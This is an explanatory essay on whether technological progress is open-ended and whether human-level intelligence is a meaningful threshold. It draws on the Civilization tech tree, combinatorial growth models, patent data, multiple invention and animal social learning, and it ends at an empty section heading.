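# Is human technological progress open-ended, and is human-level intelligence a meaningful threshold?

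## What do the two questions ask?

Technological progress is the growth, over generations, in what people can make and do. Most of it comes from building on what already exists. The makers of the first steam locomotives, for example, needed iron, boilers and rails before they could combine them. This process is often pictured as a "tech tree", a map that links each technology to the earlier ones it needed or drew on. The first question is whether a civilisation can keep developing new technologies for ever or will at some point run out of them. Minds more capable than human ones, whether biological or artificial, may be possible, and the second question is whether they could develop technologies that people never could or would only develop the same ones sooner.

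"Open-ended" and "human-level" each have several meanings, and an answer that is right under one meaning can be wrong under another.

### The tech tree

The idea of a technology tree comes from games. In 1980 the British designer Francis Tresham published Civilization, a board game in which each player guides a people from the beginnings of farming to the arrival of Rome. Tabletop Gaming's *‘In 200 years people will be playing this game’* (2019), an interview with Tresham, describes the tree, in which each discovery opened the way to more sophisticated ones, as the game's most radical feature. Tresham remembered inventing it more or less spontaneously. Sid Meier's computer game of the same name made the tree famous in 1991, and there is a small dispute over who deserves credit for it. In his Designer Notes for the strategy game Old World, Soren Johnson treats the tree as an innovation of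 the computer game. He says the closest thing in the board game was a system of discounts on technology cards, and Meier has always maintained that the board game was not a big influence on him.

In Meier's game the links are strict requirements. CivFanatics' *Civilization Manual*, a fan's transcription of the original booklet, lists two prerequisites for each advance. Railroad needs Steam Engine and Bridge Building, and Industrialization needs Railroad and Banking, so a player who has Railroad but not Banking cannot develop Industrialization. Will Slocombe's *Playing Games with Technology* counts roughly 70 to 90 technologies in each game of the series and identifies the designers' assumptions, which are that every technology belongs to a tree fixed in advance, that no line of research is a dead end, and that no civilisation ever forgets what it has learned.

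Real chains of invention are messier, as an essay in Asterisk shows by tracing one from the handgun to the cinema. The astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of Samuel Colt's revolver for a camera that took pictures in quick succession, which he built to record Venus crossing the sun in 1874. Étienne-Jules Marey, who studied movement, developed Janssen's idea into a "photographic gun". Thomas Edison met Marey in Paris in 1889, and two years later Edison and William Dickson invented the kinetograph, by most accounts the first movie camera. Nobody knows what Marey and Edison discussed, so Marey's influence on the kinetograph is likely but unconfirmed. The essay also describes its author's map of more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 connections. The map is strictly a directed acyclic graph, which means that its arrows run from earlier inventions to later ones without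 looping back, and that one invention can build on several others.

Real inventors can see only the part of the technology tree that has already been discovered, whereas a player of the game Civilization can look up the whole tree before the first turn. Nobody at Colt's factory, for example, was researching cinema. This is why the size of the real tree is an open question.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

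Civilopedia's *Future Tech*, an entry in an online guide to Civilization VI, describes the game's last technology, which is also named Future Tech. A player who has researched satellites, robotics, nanotechnology and nuclear fusion can move on to it and complete it as many times as they like. Each completion adds points to the score but unlocks nothing, so research can continue endlessly without producing new inventions.

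That separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first, that knowledge never runs out, is fairly easy to defend. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, so mathematicians will always have another prime to find, and the decimal digits of pi never end either. But a few dozen digits of pi are more than any engineer needs. The second claim, that useful capabilities never run out, is much more demanding because it means that there will always be something worth doing that nobody could do before. The Asterisk essay reflects this difference by defining technology as only the knowledge that people create for a practical purpose and put into physical form, which does not obviously include the trillionth digit of pi.

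Technology could also improve forever without being open-ended. Suppose that engineers build an endless series of heat engines that reach a half, then three quarters, then seven eighths of the efficiency that thermodynamics allows, and so on. Each engine is more efficient than the one before it, but none passes the limit. A process is open-ended only if it can keep producing new and useful things with no fixed limit of this sort. If all technology behaves like these engines, a civilisation approaches technological maturity, the state in which it has nearly every important capability that physical law allows.

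The claim that growth never slows is about pace, and it can be false even if there is always more to invent. Suppose a civilisation makes one major invention in each of the years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By year *t* it has made about log₂ *t* + 1 inventions, a number that eventually exceeds any bound, so the inventions never run out. But the eleventh arrives in year 1,024 and the twenty-first after more than a million years. Growth, measured as a percentage per year, falls towards zero.

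A later version of the Civilization VI rules falls on the other side of this line. In that version, described in another edition of Civilopedia's *Future Tech*, each repeat also raises production towards projects by 5% in all of the player's cities. If the bonuses add up, the first repeat lifts production from 100 to 105 and the twentieth from 195 to 200, a gain of only 2.6%. Output rises without limit, but its percentage growth falls with each repeat, and the player still never gets a new kind of machine.

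A person who believes there will always be more to discover and a person who believes progress is slowing down may not disagree.

### Three meanings of "human level"

Some writers think the human mind has crossed a threshold of generality, a supposed point beyond which a mind can learn or understand anything that any mind can. The physicist David Deutsch calls beings past that point "universal explainers". Such a threshold is all or nothing, so a slow student and a great mathematician are on the same side of it, and any artificial mind that crossed it would be too.

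More often, "human-level" refers to a place on a scale of performance. Each task has its own human range, which runs from poor to outstanding human performance. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding predictor. The paper's illustration compares two imaginary systems across 20 domains. The savant beats humans in two of them and the superintelligence in 17, so even the superintelligence is worse than a person at a few things. This is consistent with the usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in *virtually* all domains of interest.

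The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which humans a machine is compared with. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes accounts that compare a machine with an individual person from accounts, such as Bostrom's, that also include humanity's combined intellectual capability. A machine could outperform every living physicist individually and still fall well short of what the profession can do collectively.

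The replacement point is when machines can do the work of human researchers without them. Price complicates this definition, because a machine that matched a researcher but cost a thousand times her salary would meet it, yet few laboratories would buy one. Bostrom's model of machine progress distinguishes several such points. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on his book, says that in this model a machine first passes human level. It then reaches a "crossover", where most of the input to its further improvement comes from the machine itself, and later still a single system matches the whole of human civilisation. A machine at crossover has not reached the replacement point if people still supply the rest of the input and the work would stop without it.

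Ordinary examples show how these meanings differ. A calculator is far beyond human level at arithmetic, yet it has no generality and could not run a laboratory. A person can understand every rule of chess and follow an explanation of why a move was good, but still lose every time to a program that can do nothing else. So even if people have crossed the threshold of generality, we can infer very little from that about where the human range lies on any particular scale. A large enough collection of narrow systems might also one day do all the work of a research institute although none of them could learn a new subject. In that case, machines would reach the replacement point before they reached generality.

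### Kind and degree

Whether a more capable mind would differ in kind or only in degree depends on how one defines those terms. In *Intellect*, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) defines a difference in degree as having more or less of a shared property, as when one runway is longer than another. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, such as a backbone. Adler calls a difference in kind "superficial" when an underlying difference in degree produces it. For example, people can walk on ice and swim in water, but the molecules are the same and only their motion differs. Adler argues that humans differ radically in kind from other animals because only humans think in concepts. He concedes, though, that the difference would be superficial if neurology could explain conceptual thought through differences in degree between brains.

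Adler's test, which treats a missing property as a difference in kind, is too easy to meet when comparing minds. A bat finds its way with ultrasound, which people cannot hear, so by this test the two differ in kind, even though a person with a sonar set can get much the same information. For technology, the relevant difference is in reach: two minds differ in kind if one can do something that the other never could, given any amount of time and any tools. They differ in degree if both can do the same things but one does them faster, more reliably or with fewer resources. This definition leaves open what causes a difference in kind. A slightly larger brain might produce one, just as slightly faster molecules turn ice into water.

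The word "tools" needs some limit. If a person may use a smarter mind as a tool, no difference in kind can exist, since the person can always ask that mind for the answer. A fair test would allow paper, telescopes and ordinary software, but not handing over the thinking. The line between using ordinary software and handing over the thinking is not obvious.

Differences in degree are also easy to underrate. If one mind needs an afternoon to find a proof and another needs ten million years, they differ only in degree, but for practical purposes the slower one will never find it.

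Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". At a thousand times human speed, a decade of thought would take under four days. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

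*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, compares this to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. In the post's example, a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

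Speed superintelligence, by definition, differs from a human mind in degree. The definition of quality superintelligence does not settle whether it differs in degree or in kind, though it sounds like a difference in kind. The reading-group post describes it as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage *in practice*, which is a much weaker claim than that humans could never manage them. *AI as IA* (2025) observes that writers typically explain superintelligence as more of the general intelligence that humans have, which describes a difference in degree. Bostrom also argues that each form could eventually build the others, which makes the boundaries between them less firm than the definitions suggest.

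### Where the two questions meet

Progress is "endless" if useful capabilities never run out, and a mind is "general" if it is past the threshold of generality. Answering yes or no to each question gives four cases, which differ in what a more capable mind could add.

| | Humans are general | Humans are not general |
|---|---|---|
| The tree is finite | The same capabilities, sooner and more cheaply. People would get to the end eventually. | Possibly a limited set of capabilities that people would never find by themselves. |
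| The tree is endless | A lead that need never close, though no single branch is beyond people. | Possibly an unlimited supply of capabilities that people would never find by themselves. |

The left-hand column contains only differences in degree, but their effects differ between its two rows. Suppose that a finite tree holds 10,000 years of work at human speed, and that another civilisation climbs it ten times as fast as humans do. That civilisation finishes in 1,000 years, and the humans catch up 9,000 years later. On an endless tree, the humans never catch up, and the gap grows every year by nine years' worth of human work.

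The arithmetic assumes that thinking limits the rate of technological progress. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name, similarly describes human brain power as arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If experiments or materials are the limit instead, a mind that thinks ten times as fast would make progress less than ten times as fast.

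The right-hand column includes "possibly" because a mind can fall short of generality without missing anything useful. The ideas it can never grasp might have no practical application, or it might be able to gain the same capability another way.

The easiest case to overlook is the one where the tree is endless but humans are not general, because to those humans it can look like the case where they are general. People could never stop inventing and still miss an unlimited number of branches, just as someone counting 2, 4, 6, 8 can go on forever without reaching 3.

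## How do inventions depend on earlier ones, and is their order fixed?

Inventions usually depend on several earlier ones, so a map of them is a directed acyclic graph and not a tree, where each branch grows out of exactly one other. The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, lists movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and the wine press as the ingredients of Gutenberg's printing press. The graph has no loops as long as each version of a technology has its own place on it. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more steam engines, but an engine built in 1712 can help to supply coal for an engine built in 1776 and not the other way round.

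### A map of past inventions

Étienne Fortier-Dubois drew the map of more than 1,550 technologies and described it in Asterisk. He includes an invention if it gave people a new capability, and he usually takes having its own Wikipedia page as a sign that it belongs. The map includes the Benz car of 1885 but not the ordinary car models that followed. He leaves out art, games, business models and political events. His definition of a technology requires an intention, a practical purpose and a physical form. He admits that some cases fit it awkwardly, such as rubber vulcanisation, which was a lucky accident, and software, which is barely physical.

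He dates each invention by its first practical version or, for prehistory, by the oldest archaeological evidence. This can be a judgement call. For example, Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, two American companies reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays in 1968.

The links matter more than the dates for the question of order. Fortier-Dubois drew a link wherever he found an invention described as an improvement, application or consequence of an earlier one. A link means that the earlier invention led to the later one, but not necessarily that the later one needed it. For example, Colt's revolver led to Janssen's camera, but Eadweard Muybridge photographed a galloping horse in 1878 with a row of cameras and no revolving mechanism. When several people invented something independently, the map shows only the first invention unless the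 others had different consequences, so we can't use it to measure how often this happens.

The map also has too few links. It has about 1,700, or 1.1 per technology, and would have 1,549 if every technology but the first had exactly one predecessor. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) lists four ingredients for the incandescent light bulb alone: electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. Fortier-Dubois says that many links are still missing. For *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, about 35 times as many as the map has. They recorded dates, places and types of inventor, but not which innovations built on which.

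### How quickly combinations multiply

The economist W. Brian Arthur argues that people build every new technology from components that already exist, and that the new technology can then become a component of others. He and Wolfgang Polak wrote that "new technologies are never created from nothing", a line that Youn and colleagues quote. In Arthur's account, the chain starts with natural phenomena that people learn to use, such as fire.

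Ten components make 45 pairs, because each can go with nine others and this counts every pair twice (10 × 9 ÷ 2). A hundred components make 4,950 pairs. If an invention can use any number of components, each one is either in or out, so *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty components have 1,048,576 subsets, and 266 have about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

Most of these combinations are useless. Jones repeats a seminar remark, supposedly by the economist George Akerlof, that most are like chicken ice cream.

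Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) builds a model of economic growth on this kind of counting. It compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get new ones, which breeders can then cross again. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gives a worked example. Researchers start with 100 ideas and test every pair, and 1% of the pairs are useful. They add the useful ones to the stock and test the pairs this makes possible. The table shows seven rounds of this process, with the results rounded down each time.

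| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Suppose that each test costs $1 million. The sixth round costs about $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of what the American economy produced in 2020. The seventh costs $153 trillion, or about seven years of that output, so researchers can no longer test every pair. From then on, the number of new ideas is proportional to the research budget. Weitzman's main result is that long-run growth depends on how many potential ideas people can turn into usable ones, rather than on how many potential ideas exist. The economy then settles into steady exponential growth, because each new idea raises income and part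 of that income pays for more tests.

The steady growth depends on the 1% staying constant. If more complicated combinations are harder to make work, growth can slow or stop.

Jones instead assumes that ideas vary in quality and that people use only the best one for each purpose. In his simplest case, the quality of the best of *K* ideas grows in proportion to log *K*. If researchers have evaluated every recipe that *N* ingredients allow, *K* is 2ᴺ and log *K* is *N* log 2. So going from 20 ingredients to 40 multiplies the number of recipes by about a million but only doubles the quality of the best one. Growth can still be exponential in this model if the number of ingredients grows exponentially. But nobody could test 2ᴺ recipes one at a time, so Clancy interprets the model as one in which people can dismiss nearly all of them without effort. How far the yield of research has actually fallen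 has to be measured separately.

### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses "the adjacent possible" for everything that could arise next, given what exists now. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, study an equation for how it grows:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + α₁C(*M*ₜ, 1) + α₂C(*M*ₜ, 2) + α₃C(*M*ₜ, 3) + …

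Here *M*ₜ is the number of different items at time *t*, C(*M*ₜ, 2) is the number of pairs they can form, C(*M*ₜ, 3) is the number of trios, and so on. Each α is the chance that a group of a given size yields something new in the next time step. This chance falls as the groups get bigger, because larger combinations are harder to find and test.

The paper's example starts with 10 items. Each item has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a new one, each pair a 1 in 10,000 chance, each trio a 1 in a million chance, and so on. With M items, the sum simplifies to 1.01ᴹ − 1 new items per step. That is about one new item every ten steps with 10 items, 1.7 per step with 100, and about 21,000 per step with 1,000. On average, the number of items becomes infinite after 242 steps, and by the paper's formula, growing from 10 items to 100 takes roughly 195 of them.

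Steel and colleagues think human tools followed this pattern, increasing from perhaps a dozen kinds 2.6 million years ago to several hundred by the end of the Ice Age and billions of different products today.

An infinite number of products is impossible. The equation leaves out the cost of testing, which stops the explosion in Weitzman's model. A bigger problem with using the equation as evidence is that it allows only two outcomes. When Steel and colleagues let items disappear as well as appear, seven of their ten simulated runs exploded and three died out, and they prove that one or the other must happen. Invention can never level off in this model because each group of items always keeps the same chance of yielding something new, so the model assumes open-endedness rather than showing it. The match with history is also loose. Steel and colleagues compare the curve with world output over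 2,000 years, but they acknowledge that outside changes, such as mass production and better transport, could produce the same shape.

Kauffman also argues that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. *Biocosmology* (2022), which he co-wrote, makes this claim about the evolution of living things. If it also holds for technology, then nobody could ever draw a complete tech tree for the real world, as the designers of Civilization did for their game. But the order of inventions could still be fixed, even if nobody could predict it.

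### Two centuries of patents

Youn and colleagues looked for recombination in American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners describe what is new in each invention with codes from a list of about 161,000, such as one for the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. A patent counts as a combination if it has two or more codes, as 77% of all patents do. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12% now.

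Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together. Then new codes became much rarer, while new combinations kept appearing. About 60% of new patents combine codes in a new way, and about 40% reuse an existing combination. These shares have barely changed in two hundred years. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely with components that already exist. Inventors still have many combinations available, since 161,000 codes can form nearly 13 billion pairs.

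Some of the slowdown in new codes may come from how examiners assign them. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to every older patent that fits, so a code created in 1960 could have its "first use" in 1860. Codes can also make a radical invention look modest. The patent for recombinant DNA, which helped found the biotechnology industry, has 24 codes, and 20 of them come from the same broad class.

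Inventors do not pick combinations at random. The same ones appear in many patents, which would almost never happen if inventors chose blindly from so many possibilities.

### What prerequisites leave open

Prerequisites alone do not fix a complete order. If each of ten inventions needs the one before it, they can arrive in only one order. If they form two separate chains of five, there are 252 possible orders, and if none of them needs any other, there are more than 3.6 million. Electric lighting could not have come before people learned to generate electricity, but the zip fastener could have come before or after electric lighting. A fixed order would therefore require something else, such as physics or economic demand, to narrow the many sequences that prerequisites allow to one.

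Weitzman's model suggests that without such a force, history could vary a lot. Two isolated civilisations might both reach the seventh round of the table, each with the capacity to run 21 million of the 153 million tests. If they chose at random, only about one in seven of one civilisation's new inventions would also appear in the other. If they had the same needs and could tell which combinations looked promising, the overlap could be much larger. The main evidence for how large it is in practice comes from inventions that people have made more than once.

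### Simultaneous invention

In a paper on whether inventions are inevitable, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. They thought further research could extend the list considerably, according to Heleo. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Merton also noticed that people had been independently discovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. He thought multiple discovery was normal and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining.

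The best-known case is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on 14 February 1876. Accounts disagree about who was first. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), puts Bell ahead by a few hours, while the technology writer Kevin Kelly puts Gray ahead by three hours.

Kelly's *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, makes the fullest case that inventions are inevitable. One of his better examples comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear scientists from sharing results. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the "four-factor formula", which engineers use to calculate how much material a chain reaction needs. But they used different notation and assumptions, and only two used the formula in their experiments. Kelly concludes that the general idea of an invention is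 inevitable but its details are not. For example, historians have found 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, and the bulbs differed in filament, voltage and shape.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that people discover the tech tree rather than design it, and that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join. Their examples include the modern process for smelting aluminium, which an American and a Frenchman each found in 1886, and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle reportedly first ran within a month or so of each other in 1937. They also estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became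 available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

These cases are good evidence that several people can often take the next step once the prerequisites are in place, but much weaker evidence that those prerequisites had to arise. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, read about the same discoveries and were both trying to improve the telegraph. If the science of the 1860s had developed differently, both might have been working on something else in 1876. The wartime nuclear teams had also all learned the same physics before the war. We would have to compare societies that developed separately to find out whether there are other routes.

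The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric inventions, besides farming, that appeared independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which each region made them and found a correlation of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would be a perfect match. Those are high correlations for such rough dates. But Troeng listed only inventions that all three regions made, so inventions unique to one region couldn't lower the correlation. Some of the order is also trivial, since nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade.

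Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, who met in 1519 after their societies had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, dyed cotton clothes and tax officials. Separate societies can therefore arrive at many of the same things, but the comparison doesn't show that they do so in the same order, and a list of similarities leaves out the differences.

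### How common is it?

Lists of simultaneous inventions prove that several people can have the same idea, but they don't show how often this happens. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, nobody compiled these lists from a complete survey of ideas.

Clancy reviewed several attempts to count simultaneous discoveries and repeated inventions, and Potter reports the results. About 2–3% of scientific discoveries seem to be simultaneous, and an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within the next decade. The second figure is uncertain because the studies of inventions disagree. Inventions are also harder to count in general. Several teams often share the credit for a scientific discovery, and INSEAD Knowledge describes a method that uses this shared credit to find simultaneous discoveries, but the author warns that credit for technology works differently.

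If the world replaced missing inventors at a rate of only 8% per decade, the typical invention would take more than 80 years to turn up again, which would count heavily against the idea that inventions arrive on schedule. The real rate is probably far higher, because people have little reason to reinvent something they can already buy or read about. Kelly makes a similar point about science. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, wrote of dropping a line of research when he saw that others had taken it up, and no list of simultaneous discoveries includes the results he might have found. Counts of duplicates therefore give only a lower bound on how replaceable inventors are.

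Kelly thinks the strongest evidence is what scientists report. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American researchers, 46% said that someone else had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16% said it had happened at least three times. These figures can be consistent with the estimate of 2–3%, which counts discoveries rather than scientists. Most scientists can be beaten to a result at least once even if most results have only one discoverer. If each result has a 2.5% chance of being a duplicate, a scientist who publishes 40 results has a 64% chance of at least one duplicate, which is close to the 62% in the survey.

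The statistics of multiple discovery can even be used to argue against inevitability. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,546 cases and found that the numbers with two, three, four or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this to mean that who discovers what is more or less random. But a Poisson distribution also includes ideas that nobody finds, which can't appear on any list of discoveries. If the average idea has one discoverer, then 26% of ideas have two or more, 37% have exactly one and 37% have none.

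### Late, lost and missing inventions

Some inventions appeared long after they became possible, though such delays should be rare if inventions quickly follow what makes them possible. People in the Middle East learned to blow glass about 2,000 years ago, and the Egyptians had used water clocks for some 1,500 years before that. The ingredients for an hourglass were therefore available for more than a thousand years before the earliest sign of one that Fortier-Dubois found, in an Italian painting of 1338. By then Europeans had already built fully mechanical clocks, which are far more complicated.

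Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, collects other counterexamples. Drago also has a stake in the argument, since he co-founded Workshop Labs and wants companies to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas and still loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Real civilisations also forget technologies, unlike those in the computer game. The Greeks built a geared device for astronomical calculations in the second century BC, and nobody matched its complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for well over a thousand years.

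The same invention can also have different consequences in different places. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it saved them much less work than it saved European printers because Chinese script has thousands of characters. A map of inventions would show movable type as the same item in both places, even though very different developments followed from it.

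Barnett and colleagues can answer that a delay doesn't put a society on a different technological path. The wheel did reach Mexico, and engineers today make better concrete than the Romans did. Barnett and colleagues also limit their claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they explain the absence of human cloning by saying that its benefits would take decades to arrive. Drago objects that this makes the claim impossible to test, because they could dismiss any technology that arrived early or late as not decisive. He is right unless they say in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a delay is acceptable. But Drago's example of the wheel is weak. Europeans brought it to Mexico, so we can't tell whether the Aztecs would have started using carts in another 500 years.

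Governments have also changed the order on purpose. Drago's examples are the Apollo programme and renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Solar power might well have become cheap eventually without subsidies, but getting cheap solar power in 2020 rather than 2070 makes a big difference, especially if other inventions depend on it.

Invention is also far more concentrated than one would expect if it followed automatically from its prerequisites. Buera and colleagues find that over the past three centuries, one or two countries at a time, with less than a tenth of the world's population, produced half of its innovations. Many other rich countries had access to much of the same knowledge but invented little. They may have been slower, or they may have had no need to invent what they could copy.

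The evidence best supports a loosely fixed order. Dependencies between inventions rule out most sequences, and inventors who share a body of knowledge often arrive at the same next step. But that step can take centuries, and demand, policy and luck seem to strongly influence the order of inventions that don't depend on each other.

### What a fixed order would mean for more capable minds

If the order of inventions is fixed, greater intelligence would change the pace of progress much more than its route, because a more intelligent inventor has the same next steps available as anyone else and takes them sooner. Kelly applies this to Einstein, citing the biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought that someone else would have found relativity, "but not for at least ten years or more". Kelly concludes that even the greatest genius can get ahead of the inevitable by maybe ten years, although Isaacson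 gave ten years as a minimum.

When each invention depends on the one before it, small time savings add up. A mind that saved ten years on each of twenty successive steps would finish two centuries early. It might also skip some steps. Clockmakers did not need the hourglass, so a better designer could have skipped it, but any designer would have needed some way to shape a clock's parts.

If the order of inventions is loose, as the evidence suggests, intelligence has more influence on the path technology takes. Once there are far more combinations than anyone can test, progress depends on choosing well which ones to try. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered his mind, and a mind with better judgement might try things that human researchers would never get round to. But Clancy describes a model by the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander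 Oettl, who argue that any AI, however good, would eventually face too many combinations to search efficiently.

All of the evidence for convergence among inventors also comes from humans. Bell and Gray had similar brains as well as similar knowledge, and the first farmers on different continents had similar brains too. Barnett and colleagues point to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately into much the same design, as a sign that the world itself favours certain solutions. Drago counters that evolution also produced different designs, such as the eight eyes of spiders. If human inventors converge because physics leaves them few good options, very different minds should converge on the same inventions too. But humans may converge because they think alike, in which case other minds might find inventions that people have missed for centuries.

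## Why does human technology keep accumulating when animal traditions stop?

Many animals learn from one another, but only humans have built up a stock of techniques that keeps growing. Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years, and perhaps for millions, without getting far beyond sticks, leaves and stones. Humans pass on knowledge and techniques and improve them over generations, a process called cumulative culture. If a sudden new ability made this possible, another new ability might bring a comparable change for some future mind. But if old abilities gradually improved until they were good enough, a more capable mind might only do faster what people already do.

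### The ratchet

In 1993 Michael Tomasello and two other psychologists compared human culture to a ratchet, a wheel that can only turn forward. Somebody improves a tool, others copy the improvement accurately, and the next inventor starts from there. In this view, apes have ideas too, but other apes don't copy them well enough, so each generation starts again near the beginning. The argument drew on the studies of social learning available at the time, according to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*.

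Accurate copying matters a great deal when a technique has many steps. Suppose a technique has ten steps and a learner gets each one right 95% of the time. The learner gets all ten right only 60% of the time, and the chance that the technique passes intact through ten learners in a row is 0.6%. If learners get each step right 99% of the time, that chance rises to 37%. Real learners can correct some mistakes by trial and error, so these figures exaggerate the difference.

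*Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) compared 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same set of tests. Some tests covered physical skills, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, and others covered social skills, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children were right about three quarters of the time and the apes about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills, rather than simply more general intelligence, and that these skills let them learn the rest from other people.

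But the equal scores on the physical tests are partly a result of the study's design. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers deliberately chose children at an age when their physical skills roughly match those of chimpanzees. The study therefore shows that social skills develop early in humans, but it can't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning. Unlike the children, the apes also had to learn from a member of another species.

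Lewis Dean and colleagues tested the ratchet more directly in 2012, with a puzzle box that had three stages. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey reached it in 53. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached the third stage within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied each other and shared rewards, and those who received more of this help got further. This fits the ratchet well, though the children who got more help may also have differed in other ways.

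### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn

Some researchers went further and argued that apes never copy know-how, meaning the way to perform a technique. They hold that every ape tradition lies within a "zone of latent solutions", the set of things a single animal could work out for itself. On this view, other apes might draw an animal's attention to the nuts and stones, but it would then reinvent nut-cracking by itself. As evidence, they point out that captive apes have invented several techniques that appear to be traditions in the wild.

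*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. For three months, each group's enclosure held a box containing peanuts, with about 75 wooden balls around it. To get some peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, pull out a drawer in the box, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer back. The chimpanzees wanted the peanuts enough to break the lid off the box once in each group, but none of them worked the drawer.

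The researchers then trained one female in each group, and over the next two months 14 other chimpanzees learned the technique. All 14 had watched it at least nine times. One, Rachel, succeeded after nine viewings and then did it 926 times, while another, Renate, watched 406 times and never managed it.

On the same day, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka et al., 2024) reported a similar result in insects. To reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours and opened none. Bridges and colleagues could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting an extra reward under the blue tab. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator without ever getting that extra reward.

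The five bees that learned to open the box all had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned to open it. The successful bees may have followed their demonstrators so closely that they made the movement themselves, which would not require imitation.

Both experiments are strong evidence that animals can learn from others what they fail to invent alone. But in both, people invented the technique and taught it to the first animal. The animals only had to pass it on, and neither experiment tested whether they could build on it. The van Leeuwen team doubts that copying is the main obstacle to cumulative culture in animals. If they are right, the main obstacle may be that animals rarely invent anything worth copying.

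Copying also has limits. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports a 2023 experiment in which four chimpanzees failed to learn stone toolmaking from human demonstrations. Four animals are too few to draw strong conclusions about the species, but making a sharp flake requires more precise control than pulling out a drawer.

### Accumulation that stops

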